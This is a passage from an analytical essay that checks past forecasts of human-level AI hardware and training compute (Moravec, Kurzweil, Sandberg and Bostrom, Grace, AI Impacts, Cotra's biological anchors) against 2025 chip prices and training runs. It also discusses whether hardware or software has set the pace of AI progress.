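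Kurzweil had assumed that computing per dollar, which was already doubling about every year, would double faster and faster. Moravec was roughly right about how quickly computers would reach his lower estimate of the brain's computing power. But if matching the brain takes 10^16 operations per second, the computer he correctly forecast has only a hundredth of the brain's power.

### Sandberg and Bostrom, and AI Impacts

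Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) gave dates for three levels of brain emulation on a $1 million budget by extrapolating separate price trends for supercomputers and ordinary commercial hardware. Grace reproduces their dates, and the last two columns below show them recalculated from Epoch AI's average price at the end of 2025.

| Level of emulation | FLOP/s | Supercomputer trend | Commercial trend | From 2025 prices, doubling every 1.7 years | From 2025 prices, doubling every 2.5 years |
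|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neurons | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 | end of 2031 | 2034 |
| Electrophysiology | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 | 2054 | about 2068 |
| Metabolome | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 | 2071 | 2092 |

The gaps between the forecast dates imply doubling times of about 1.1 years for supercomputers and two years for commercial hardware. The supercomputer trend's forecast for spiking neurons was too early. At the end of 2025, six years after the forecast date, $1 million bought chips with a peak of 8.8 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about a tenth of what the emulation needs. A date in the early 2030s would still be well ahead of 2042, the date from the commercial-hardware trend, though a spiking model that needs 64-bit arithmetic would come later.

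Grace's own forecast replaces the fixed budget with a worker's pay of $100 an hour. In 2015 she estimated that running hardware for an hour cost about 10^-13 dollars per FLOP/s. At that price, matching the brain would have cost $3 an hour on Moravec's estimate, $1,000 on Kurzweil's, and $100,000, $1 billion and $1 trillion for the three emulations. She expected prices to fall tenfold every four years, which would bring the cost down to $100 an hour in 2019 on Kurzweil's estimate and in 2027, 2043 and 2055 for the emulations. On Moravec's estimate, the machine had become cheaper than the worker in about 2009.

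A wage of $100 an hour corresponds to a budget of about $2.6 million, so the hardware for Kurzweil's 10^16 FLOP/s has to provide 3.8 × 10^9 FLOP/s per dollar. Nvidia's V100, released in 2017, provided about 10^10, so that forecast came true if measured by the chip's peak speed. The 2027 date for 10^18 FLOP/s looks two to four years too early. At the average FLOP/s per dollar at the end of 2025, the budget buys about 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Reaching 10^18 takes another 2.1 doublings, which would finish in mid-2029 if each takes 1.7 years, or in early 2031 if each takes 2.5.

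The later dates move much further because the slower growth rate applies for longer. Grace's 2043 date becomes 2052 to 2064, and her 2055 date becomes 2069 to 2089. She started from a cautious price and assumed it would fall fast. These errors partly cancelled in the 2020s, but the growth rate dominates after that.

In 2017 AI Impacts gave a 30% chance that human-level hardware already existed, a 45% chance that it would arrive by 2040 and a 25% chance that it would come later. To count, the hardware had to cost no more than a human worker. AI Impacts estimated the brain's computing power at 1 to 34 × 10^16 FLOP/s, based on how fast it moves information, so the hardware had to provide between 0.4 × 10^10 and 13 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar. At the end of 2025 the average for AI chip purchases was already 22 times the lower figure and about two-thirds of the upper one, so it will probably pass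 the whole range by 2027, on paper. AI Impacts called its probabilities rough, and they also allowed for much higher estimates of the brain's computing power, which chips are nowhere near matching.

The next table rates the predicted dates that have passed or will soon pass. Where the budget is a sum of money or an hourly wage, the rating uses peak chip speed. The doubling times for Moravec's 1988 forecast and for Sandberg and Bostrom's follow from the spacing between their dates.

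| Forecast | Brain (FLOP/s or instructions per second) | Budget | Doubling time assumed | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | $10 million | 1.5 years | before 2010 | Right, by 2004 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | $1,000 | 1.5 years | by 2030 | Early on graphics chips, behind on ordinary processors |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | Largest machine | about 1 year | about 2008 | Right, in 2005 |
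| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 | about 1 year | 2020s | About right for speed, wrong for memory |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | $1,000 | about 1 year, shrinking | about 2020 | Short by a factor of 230 at the end of 2025 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | $1,000 | about 1 year, shrinking | about 2020 | Short by a factor of 110 at the end of 2025 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 10^18 | $1 million | 1.1 years | 2019 | Short by a factor of 11 at the end of 2025 |
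| Grace, 2015 | 10^16 | $100 an hour | 1.2 years | 2019 | Right, by 2017 |
| Grace, 2015 | 10^18 | $100 an hour | 1.2 years | 2027 | Short by a factor of 4 at the end of 2025 |

Forecasts for supercomputers were the most accurate, partly because they extended only 10 to 20 years ahead. Growing budgets also helped, since the largest machine of each generation tended to cost more than the last. Forecasts for the computing power that a fixed sum would buy did not benefit from this, and most of those that assumed a doubling time near one year gave dates that were too early.

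### The calculation from 2025 prices

By Epoch AI's figures, the average dollar spent on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025 bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second, or about 8.8 × 10^10 FLOP/s at 16 bits. This is the C in the formula.

Suppose the brain is equivalent to 10^15 FLOP/s and the budget is $1,000. Then H is 10^12 FLOP/s per dollar, and H/C is 11.4, or 3.5 doublings. At Epoch AI's rate of 1.7 years per doubling, this takes six years, until the end of 2031. At 2.5 years per doubling, a rate with better long-run support, it takes nearly nine years.

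| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | $1,000 of chips, doubling every 1.7 years | $1,000 of chips, doubling every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 2026 | 2026 |
| 10^15 | end of 2031 | late 2034 |
| 10^16 | 2037 | 2043 |
| 10^17 | 2043 | 2051 |
| 10^18 | late 2048 | 2059 |
| 10^22 | 2071 | 2092 |

Epoch AI's 90% interval for the doubling time is 1.4 to 2.3 years, which gives a date for 10^15 between late 2030 and early 2034. If the doubling time lengthens to 3.5 years, the date moves to 2038.

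These dates are slightly optimistic even for chips, because converting from bit-operations overstates the 16-bit speed of the newest Nvidia chips. At $40,000, a B300 provides about 5.6 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar at 16 bits. Starting from that figure makes every date one to one and a half years later.

### From the price of a chip to the cost of an hour

The dates above are for bare chips at peak speed. The cost of the rest of the system and the speed a program sustains vary widely between installations, so the following example uses assumed round numbers.

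A B300 has a 16-bit peak of about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s. A program that sustains 44% of that peak reaches 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. Suppose the chip costs $40,000 and the rest of the system costs another $40,000. Spread over three years of continuous use, the $80,000 comes to $3.04 an hour. The chip draws 1.1 kilowatts. If the server and cooling double that, electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour adds 22 cents an hour, for a total of about $3.26.

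The table above implies a much lower price of $11,400 in chips for 10^15 FLOP/s, or 43 cents an hour. The full purchase price of $80,000 is seven times as high, which delays any date by 2.8 doubling times. With that delay, and if the rest of the system gets cheaper as fast as the chips do, $1,000 would buy 10^15 sustained FLOP/s in about 2036 with a doubling time of 1.7 years, or 2041 with 2.5 years.

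A machine at $3.26 an hour still costs about a thirtieth as much as a worker at $100 an hour. Even if the program sustained only 4.4% of peak and needed ten such systems, it would cost about $33 an hour. Memory could make the machine more expensive than the worker. If the program needed 100 TB of DRAM, at $1.2 million, that would add $46 an hour. If all 100 TB had to be high-bandwidth memory, the program would need about 350 B300s, and the cost would rise to about $1,100 an hour.

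By Carlsmith's estimate, the arithmetic is already much cheaper than human labour, but whether the whole machine is cheaper depends on the kind of memory the program needs. If matching the brain took 10^18 FLOP/s instead, the arithmetic alone would cost about $3,300 an hour.

### How many brains fit in a data centre

Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, or about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028.

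| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Brains in Colossus 2 | Brains in Hyperion, 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 1.5 million | 3.7 million |
| 10^17 | 15,000 | 37,000 |
| 10^18 | 1,500 | 3,700 |
| 10^22 | 0.15 | 0.37 |

If a brain needs 10^15 FLOP/s, Colossus 2 has as much computing power as the brains of everyone in a large city. If a brain needs 10^18 FLOP/s, it has as much as the brains of everyone in a large secondary school. On the estimate for electrophysiology, it can't run one brain at full speed.

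These are peak speeds, so a program that sustained 40% of peak would reduce every number by 60%. Limited memory would reduce the number in the top row much more. If Colossus 2 consisted of 1.5 million H100s with 80 GB each, it would have 120,000 TB of high-bandwidth memory, enough for 1,200 separate brains of 100 TB. It could support 1.5 million brains only if they shared nearly all their memory or needed far less of it.

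### Which input matters most

The estimate of the brain's capacity adds more to the spread of dates than any other input. The table shows how far each input moves the date when the others stay fixed.

| Input | Range | Doublings | Shift at 1.7 years each | Shift at 2.5 years each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, by level of emulation | 10^15 to 10^25 FLOP/s | 33 | 56 years | 83 years |
| Brain, Carlsmith's range | 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s | 13 | 23 years | 33 years |
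| Budget | $1,000 to $2.6 million | 11 | 19 years | 28 years |
| Hardware cost and speed | Bare chips at peak, or a whole system at 44% of peak | 3 | 5 years | 7 years |

The growth rate isn't in the table because its effect depends on how far away the date is. With a doubling time of 2.5 years instead of 1.7, $1,000 buys 10^15 FLOP/s three years later, 10^18 FLOP/s 11 years later and 10^22 FLOP/s 21 years later. A high estimate of the brain's computing power therefore makes the date both later and much more sensitive to the growth rate.

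AI Impacts found something similar in 2017 when it combined ranges for all the inputs. Its narrower range for the brain put the date between 14 years in the past and 22 years in the future, a span of 36 years. A very wide set of brain estimates, with the same hardware prices and growth rates, put it between 31 years in the past and 99 years in the future, a span of 130 years.

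## Running a mind and training one

The dates so far are for hardware that could run a human-level program at human speed. Somebody also has to produce the program, which can take far more computation than running it. A neural network stores what it has learned in its parameters, adjustable numbers that work roughly like the brain's synaptic strengths. The parameters start out random, and to train the network, a developer runs it on a huge number of examples and adjusts them slightly after each batch to reduce the network's errors.

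Training compute is the total FLOP this takes. The simplest way to estimate it for a human-level program is to treat growing up as a training run. On Carlsmith's central estimate the brain does 10^15 FLOP/s, and a person takes about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, to get from birth to their most productive age. Multiplying the two gives

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

A machine that does 10^15 FLOP/s could run the adult mind but would need 32 years to train it. A developer who wants the result in 10^7 seconds, about four months, needs 100 such machines. They can split the work because copies of a network can process different examples at the same time and combine their corrections. Afterwards, the same 100 machines can run 100 copies of the mind.

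At the earlier example's price of $3.26 an hour for 10^15 sustained FLOP/s, the run would cost about $900,000. Thousands of organisations could pay that, but none has trained a human-level mind for that amount. Either the brain performs much more than 10^15 FLOP/s, or current training methods need much more computation than a child does to learn the same things.

### Six estimates from biology

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, was the best-known attempt to allow for this. TAI stands for transformative AI, by which Cotra meant a model that would make the economy grow about ten times as fast as now, or roughly 30% a year instead of 3%. She estimated how much compute it would take to train such a model with 2020 algorithms, and then when somebody could afford that much.

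She first estimated the computation needed to run the model. Her central estimate was 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times her estimate for the brain, because she expected human designs to be less efficient than evolved ones. A subjective second is the model's equivalent of one second of human thought, however long the computer takes to run it.

Next she estimated the number of parameters. Typical networks use 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter for each input, and a model might process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second to keep pace with a person. That comes to between 0.1 and 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She chose about 30, which gives 3 × 10^14 parameters, close to the number of synapses in the brain.

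Her formula for training compute is

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points

Larger networks need more data. She assumed the number of data points rises with the number of parameters to the power 0.8, although research in 2022 suggested it should rise in direct proportion. As an example, she considered a network that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person. She gave it 3 × 10^9 parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second, and assumed each data point is an hour of play. Under her scaling rule, the network needs about 6.5 × 10^10 data points, so training takes 10^11 × 3,600 × 6.5 × 10^10, or about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. In 2020 that would have cost about $200 million, which she thought was enough to explain why nobody had done it.

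She called the hour in that example the effective horizon length, meaning how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. A network that predicts the next word of a text gets feedback at every word, while one that runs a company might wait years for it. She considered the horizon length her largest uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible.

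Her argument for long horizons starts from how slowly neural networks learn. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 practised for the equivalent of 7,000 years, while professional players need only a few. A transformative model would probably have to pick up new skills about as fast as a person, so developers might need to train it specifically to be a good learner. They would score how well it mastered each of many skills, so if a skill takes months to master, each data point takes months of subjective time. Evolution also selected brains for learning over whole generations, which suggests a horizon of months or years.

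Developers can shorten the wait by having people score single steps instead of final outcomes, or by splitting long tasks into short ones. They can also train on short tasks, since the habits learned may carry over to long ones. The Dota system won games of about 20 minutes although its training horizon was about two minutes.

Real training would mix horizons, and the average is very sensitive to the mix. Suppose the horizons run from one second to a billion seconds in tenfold steps. If 80% of the data goes to one-second skills, 80% of the rest to ten-second skills, and so on, the average horizon is about 15 minutes. If each step instead takes 20% of the remaining data, the average is 4.4 years.

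Cotra therefore used three neural-network anchors, with short, medium and long horizons, and three more based on other biological quantities. The weights in the table are her probabilities that each anchor is right.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
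| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, feedback after 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation of all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution used | – | 10% |

The short-horizon figure is easy to check. According to a reader's comment on Cotra's *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), the report's median number of data points is 22 trillion. At 32 seconds each, the middle of the short range, the formula gives 10^16 × 32 × 2.2 × 10^13, or 7 × 10^30 FLOP. The other medians are harder to reproduce from single numbers because Cotra calculated with whole probability distributions.

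The genome anchor rests on the fact that evolution searched through genomes, which hold only about 750 megabytes, rather than through all possible brains. A program that compact would have few parameters to learn, so it would need less data. But each parameter would have to take part in millions of operations a second, compared with at most about a thousand in normal networks, and she doubted that researchers could design such a program soon.

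To estimate the computation done by evolution, she counted about 10^16 seconds since the first neurons and assumed that the average ancestor was something like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system does perhaps 10^4 FLOP/s. With 10^21 such animals alive at any time, the total is 10^16 × 10^4 × 10^21, or 10^41 FLOP. She thought this would very probably be enough. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game StarCraft II, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, which is less than a second of evolution by this estimate. It could do far more than the first animals with neurons.

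### Why her lifetime figure is 10^28

She raised the 10^24 FLOP in the simple calculation to 10^28 in two steps. First she multiplied it by about 1,000, a factor she called somewhat arbitrary. One reason was that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading. Another was a rough comparison in which human technology took 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture as its natural counterparts, but only 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run. Babies may also be born knowing something about faces, objects and language, which a network would have to learn.

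The second step used evidence from the market. AlphaStar's training run cost about $1 million, and many companies could have paid for one several hundred times as large. She argued that if that were enough for a transformative model, somebody would have built one, or at least something much more profitable than the AI of 2020. She therefore ruled out anything below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of values between 10^23 and 10^27. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to 10^28.

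She still gave the anchor only 5%. It would be right only if a network far smaller than a brain, trained with feedback every few seconds, were enough, or if researchers found a way within a few years to train networks on far less data.

### From FLOP to a date

Cotra turned these figures into dates by projecting how much training compute somebody could buy. She assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025 and that this amount would double every 2.5 years. The most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. Spending would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, and then grow with GDP at 3% a year.

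On these assumptions, the largest training run of 2025 uses 4 × 10^26 FLOP. The largest run's compute doubles every 1.1 years until about 2042, when spending reaches its ceiling, and every 2.3 years afterwards. The 3 × 10^34 FLOP required by the medium-horizon anchor becomes affordable in about 2066.

Better algorithms bring the date forward by reducing the FLOP required. Cotra assumed a different rate of progress for each anchor. For the lifetime anchor, she assumed that the requirement would halve every 3.5 years and fall by at most a factor of 100. If the medium-horizon requirement halves every 2.5 years from 2020, the date moves from 2066 to about 2044.

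She weighed all the anchors and put the median date for transformative AI at about 2050. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists her best guess alongside two alternatives she also published.

| Version | Chance by 2036 | Chance by 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 2% | 60% | 2090 |
| Best guess | 18% | 80% | 2050 |
| Aggressive | 45% | 90% | not given here |

Cotra's 2022 update moved her median to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. The main reason was that she now required less of the model. She had pictured one that could do nearly all the work of a remote employee, but now thought automating most AI research would be enough, since the resulting systems could soon do the rest. She also took short horizons more seriously because programming and running experiments give quick feedback.

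Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares Cotra's inputs with what happened, using a 2025 analysis by John Crox. Cotra was close on spending and price, but she expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, whereas Crox's figure is 200%. When Crox put the newer numbers into a later version of her model by Tom Davidson, the date for human-level AI was 2030, compared with Davidson's own date of 2043.

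### The anchors against actual training runs

One of the largest published estimates of the compute used to train a single model is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Developers rarely disclose these figures, and some models of 2026 have probably used more. At $3.26 an hour for 10^15 sustained FLOP/s, a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run would cost about $450 million. Cotra's inputs for 2025 imply a run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is close to the Grok 4 estimate because two errors nearly cancelled: she assumed about twice the spending and a third of the FLOP per dollar.

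Grok 4's training compute is about 500 times the simple lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOP, which assumes the brain does 10^15 FLOP/s. Economic growth has not risen tenfold, so on that assumption even 500 lifetimes of brain computation were not enough to train a transformative model with the methods of 2025.

The result depends on the estimate of the brain's computing power. At 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range, a lifetime comes to 10^26 FLOP and training Grok 4 took five times that, while at 10^18 FLOP/s it took half a lifetime's worth. The comparison is also weak evidence about what better algorithms could do. A child learns within a single lifetime, so some learning procedure is that efficient, at least for a brain that starts with what evolution gave it.

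Cotra's own lifetime anchor has not been ruled out, since Grok 4 used only a twentieth of its 10^28 FLOP. But developers have now trained models across most of the range that she had discounted on market evidence. In 2020 nobody had paid for a run of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, and she inferred from this that such runs wouldn't be transformative. Companies have since paid for them, and the resulting models were very valuable but not transformative.

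The other anchors can't be tested this way, because Grok 4 fell short of the short-horizon median by a factor of 20,000 and of the medium-horizon median by a factor of 60 million. Alexander nevertheless considers the shortest horizon ruled out, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and some that take hours, without being human-level. He seems to confuse the length of a task with Cotra's horizon, which is the delay before feedback during training. A trained model may be able to do tasks much longer than that delay. Language models get much of their training from predicting the next word, and they can now do work that takes people hours. Developers also train them on longer tasks that are scored only at the end, so the evidence isn't clean, but it suggests that training with quick feedback is less limiting than Cotra feared.

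### How much of the growth was money

GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so the largest known runs grew about 1,700-fold in the five years to Grok 4. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. The cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year, and performance per dollar has improved 1.5-fold a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these rates give a little over fivefold a year, which accounts for all the growth in training compute.

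On a logarithmic scale, which is the fair way to divide exponential growth, spending supplied about three-quarters of the growth and price-performance about one-quarter. Spending here covers using more chips and using them for longer, because a run that lasts twice as long costs twice as much. The periods don't match exactly, and other figures for total growth are lower. Crox's figure, also based on Epoch AI's work, is lower, at 3.6-fold a year, perhaps because it includes projections for the next few years.

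A forecaster in 2020 who extrapolated only FLOP/s per dollar would have missed nearly all of this growth. At 1.5 times a year, price-performance grows about tenfold in the time training compute took to grow 10,000-fold. With a fixed budget, the 10,000-fold increase would have taken until about 2043. In the formula, the budget's growth factor G has been more than twice R.

People who did consider spending often expected its growth to stop. In 2018 OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest AI projects had been doubling every 3.5 months since 2012. *On AI and Compute* (2019) describes a reply by Ryan Carey, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, who pointed out that the growth came mostly from larger budgets and that even Google could not sustain it for long. According to the post, the trend could last at most about two and a half more years. The post also used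 Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16 FLOP/s for the brain to calculate that 18 years of a brain's computation is about 10^25 FLOP, an amount that a project would use in under a year if the trend held.

The trend did not hold. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, used about 10^23 FLOP in 2017, and according to Cotra, the largest training run of 2019 used no more. In 2020, GPT-3 still used only about a thirtieth of 10^25 FLOP. Carey was right that tenfold annual growth would end, but budgets then kept growing 3.5-fold a year for much longer than his argument seemed to allow.

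Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, made a larger mistake in the same direction. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's inputs with superforecasters' predictions in a 2022 tournament. Their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and they expected that cost to double only about every eight years. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 was much more accurate.

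### When spending slows

Spending can't grow 3.5-fold a year for long. At that rate, the cost of the largest training run would rise from $450 million in July 2025 to more than 1% of US GDP, about $300 billion, in late 2030. Cotra had expected it to reach that level in the early 2040s. Epoch AI thinks the current trends can continue through 2030, and Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) forecasts that compute growth will start slowing in about 2029.

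The supply of chips could slow the growth of training compute sooner. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year while the computing power of the chips sold grows only 2.5-fold, the run's share of the world's AI chips doubles every year. Starting from 1%, the largest run would need all of them within seven years. Chip sales would have to grow faster, or the growth of training compute would have to fall towards 2.5-fold a year.

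If spending stayed fixed as a share of GDP, training compute would grow only as fast as chips get cheaper and the economy expands, about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase would take more than five years, compared with 17 months at the current pace. The table shows when the largest run would reach each of Cotra's medians, starting from Grok 4 and assuming no algorithmic progress.

| Anchor | Multiple of Grok 4 | Fivefold growth throughout | Spending levels off at 1% of GDP | Budget fixed at its 2025 level |
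|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 20 | 2027 | 2027 | 2033 |
| Short horizon | 20,000 | 2031 | 2034 | 2050 |
| Genome | 6 million | 2035 | 2047 | 2064 |
| Medium horizon | 60 million | 2036 | 2053 | 2070 |
| Long horizon | 200 billion | 2041 | 2072 | 2090 |
| Evolution | 200 trillion | 2045 | 2088 | 2108 |

The second column of dates is based on chip performance per dollar continuing to grow 49% a year. If it doubled every 2.5 years instead, the long waits after 2030 would be about 40% longer.

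A slowdown also changes how the odds are spread over time. Suppose a forecaster has no idea how much compute is needed and gives every tenfold increase the same chance of being enough. While training compute grows fivefold a year, each year covers 70% of a tenfold increase on a log scale. At 1.5-fold a year, it covers less than 20%. Each year before spending levels off would therefore have about four times the chance of success of each year afterwards.

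## What hardware leaves out: algorithms, data and knowledge

A developer with enough hardware to train and run a human-level mind would still need a program to train and data to train it on. Some forecasters expect these to follow soon after cheap hardware, because researchers with faster machines can try more ideas. Others think we can't use hardware trends to predict when the missing knowledge will arrive.

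### The case that hardware sets the pace

Moravec blamed AI's slow start on a lack of computing power. While general computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, shrinking budgets kept AI programs at about 1 MIPS. By 1990 a $1,000 personal computer ran at 1 MIPS, and researchers had no reason to buy anything cheaper. The computing power available to a single AI program then roughly doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998.

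Programs soon began to do things that had been out of reach. Software that read printed text became good when ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS, though programmers still had to describe the parts of letters by hand. Above 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. In 1996 a program called EQP proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. The proof took five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and would have taken nearly five years at 1 MIPS.

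Chess is Moravec's best evidence, because chess programs had fast machines all along. Computer companies lent their most powerful models for the publicity. Chess programs' ratings rose from about 800 in 1956, a beginner's level, to over 2,700 in 1997, a world champion's. Moravec attributed the rise above all to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a program could examine, but also to a few good ideas, stored openings and endings, and better scoring of positions. Ten million is about 23 doublings, so even if that increase explained the entire rise, each doubling would have added only about 80 points.

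Later chess programs relied less on speed. Deep Fritz beat a world champion in 2006 while examining 1/25 as many positions per second as Deep Blue, so it must have selected and evaluated positions much better.

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn by trial and error, made a broader version of Moravec's case. He argued that AI researchers keep making the mistake of planning as if their computing power were fixed, so they build human knowledge of a task into their programs. This helps at first, but over little more than the length of a project, computing gets so much cheaper that general methods able to use the extra power overtake the specialised ones.

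Sutton gave four examples. Chess programs won by searching huge numbers of moves, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode an expert's understanding. Go programs won the same way twenty years later, but also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that relied on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and other features.

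All four examples also needed new ideas. Faster computers helped Go programs become strong, but somebody also had to work out how to combine search with learning. Sutton himself wrote that progress came when computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use". Researchers can use his lesson to decide which kind of method to look for, but not to predict how long it will take to find one.

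### Hanson's objections

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) asked whether progress depended on the typical AI researcher's computer or on the largest one any of them could use. If the typical computer mattered, a funder could speed up the field by firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. If the largest mattered, Moravec had to show that nobody in AI had a fast machine before 1990. Hanson, an economist, thought some researchers had used the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors.

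Moravec replied that he had spent part of 1992 trying to run a robot's mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. He tried about half a dozen approaches, but the processors communicated so slowly that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 on his desktop workstation. Other users had similar trouble, he said, and the few machines that AI laboratories owned got very little use.

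Moravec answered the point about firing researchers with a small model. Suppose human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, the price of computing halves every year, and 1,000 researchers each use a computer that costs $100,000 a year and starts at 100 MIPS. Everyone's computer is then fast enough in year 20. If the field keeps only ten researchers and divides the same computing budget among them, each has a machine 100 times as powerful, and these machines are fast enough in year 14. Firing 99% of the field gains only six years, and the remaining ten people have to make all the necessary discoveries in that time. He didn't think they could, because discoveries depend partly on luck and more people get more chances.

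Hanson thought the model left out the most important part, which was how many trials the discoveries would take, what each would cost and how the number of trials depended on the number of researchers. If adding researchers didn't make each one less productive, the best plan would be to stop research immediately and hire millions of people as soon as the hardware became cheap enough.

Moravec ended this exchange with a weaker claim than the one in his paper. He accepted that if a few researchers suddenly got 100 trillion operations a second, other bottlenecks would appear. He thought hardware determined the rate of progress as long as enough people were working on the problem and computing power was their scarcest resource. Those conditions may well have held in 1998, but a forecaster can't assume they will continue to hold until the hardware matches a brain.

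Hanson's other objection was to Moravec's choice of fields. Chess, vision, speech and handwriting had improved along with computers, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed to depend on speed. These researchers worked on problems where a program seemed to need more knowledge, which they had no reason to expect faster computers to supply.

Moravec thought those researchers had made a huge mistake by trying to copy only the conscious surface of thought. He argued that most human skill is unconscious and needs terabytes of accumulated knowledge as well as trillions of operations a second. Hanson asked whether he therefore accepted that progress in acquiring this knowledge might not keep pace with progress in hardware. Moravec answered only that computing power was the limit for the time being, and that a future robot industry would pay for gathering the data.

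Hanson was right that knowledge was a separate requirement. But researchers who tried to write it down by hand made slow progress, most famously in Cyc, a project to give computers common sense by entering millions of facts and rules. Language models later learned much of the same knowledge by training on text, which took enormous amounts of computation. Hardware therefore helped even in the fields that had seemed least dependent on it, although this took about twenty years and a new method.

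Włodzisław Duch, a Polish researcher who also commented on the paper, wrote that speed was only one necessary condition and that a machine also needed the right structure. He cited Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s, which had promised machines that could make huge numbers of logical inferences per second but, in his view, achieved little. Moravec replied that nobody expects a mouse to reach human intelligence, even though a human brain is only about 1,000 times the size of a mouse's. AI researchers, he said, had been trying to reach human intelligence with a hundred-millionth of the computing power he thought a human brain had.

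This reply supports a minimum requirement for computing power, since a program with far too little will fail however good its design. It doesn't show that a program with enough power will succeed. An elephant's brain is about three times the size of a person's, but elephants aren't more intelligent than people.

### Lanier and Kurzweil on software

The virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier argued in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000) that software was failing to keep up with hardware and might never do so. Around 1990, a program took about an hour to index the files on his laptop. Ten years later he had a laptop that was better in every way, but indexing took all night.

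One reason is that a program's work often grows faster than its data. Suppose a program compares every file with every other. With 100 times as many files, it makes 10,000 times as many comparisons, so a computer 100 times as fast takes 100 times as long. The parts of a computer also improve at different rates. In Lanier's case, disk capacity had grown faster than read speed.

Lanier thought an even bigger problem was what he called brittleness. A small error can stop a large program entirely, and as programs grow, programmers spend more and more time making old and new parts work together. He saw no evidence that hardware was improving fast enough to overcome these problems without new ideas. He also doubted that a neural network could simply grow until it could rewrite its own software. He argued that systems that change quickly seem to change only in small ways, just as germs soon become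 resistant to a drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls.

In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) agreed that enough hardware was "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level intelligence, but he thought software was improving exponentially too. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while computing per dollar doubled every year. As an example, he compared a $5,000 speech-recognition program from 1985, which had a vocabulary of 1,000 words and required three hours of training, with a $50 program from 2001, which had a vocabulary of 100,000 words and required five minutes.

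The speech example doesn't separate software gains from hardware gains, because the newer program ran on a much faster computer. With productivity doubling every six years, programmers would become 32 times as productive over thirty years, while computing per dollar would grow a billionfold at Kurzweil's rate. If human-level AI needed much more software than programmers could write in 2001, his own figures would make software the bottleneck.

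Kurzweil expected to avoid most of that programming by copying the brain's methods. He thought it conservative to expect detailed models of its several hundred regions within thirty years, or by about 2031. He cited Lloyd Watts, who had modelled more than a dozen regions involved in hearing and used the models to pick out one speaker against background noise. With five years left, researchers are still very far from having detailed models of the whole brain.

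AI developers found another way around Lanier's problem. A language model's code is fairly short, and nearly everything the model can do depends on billions of numbers that it learns from data. A few wrong numbers rarely stop the model from working, so it is much less brittle than a large hand-written program. Kurzweil had mentioned neural networks as one way to make a system more complex without making it more brittle, and that part of his reply has held up far better than his timetable for copying the brain. Lanier's complaint still applies to most ordinary software, but AI needed less of that software than he supposed.

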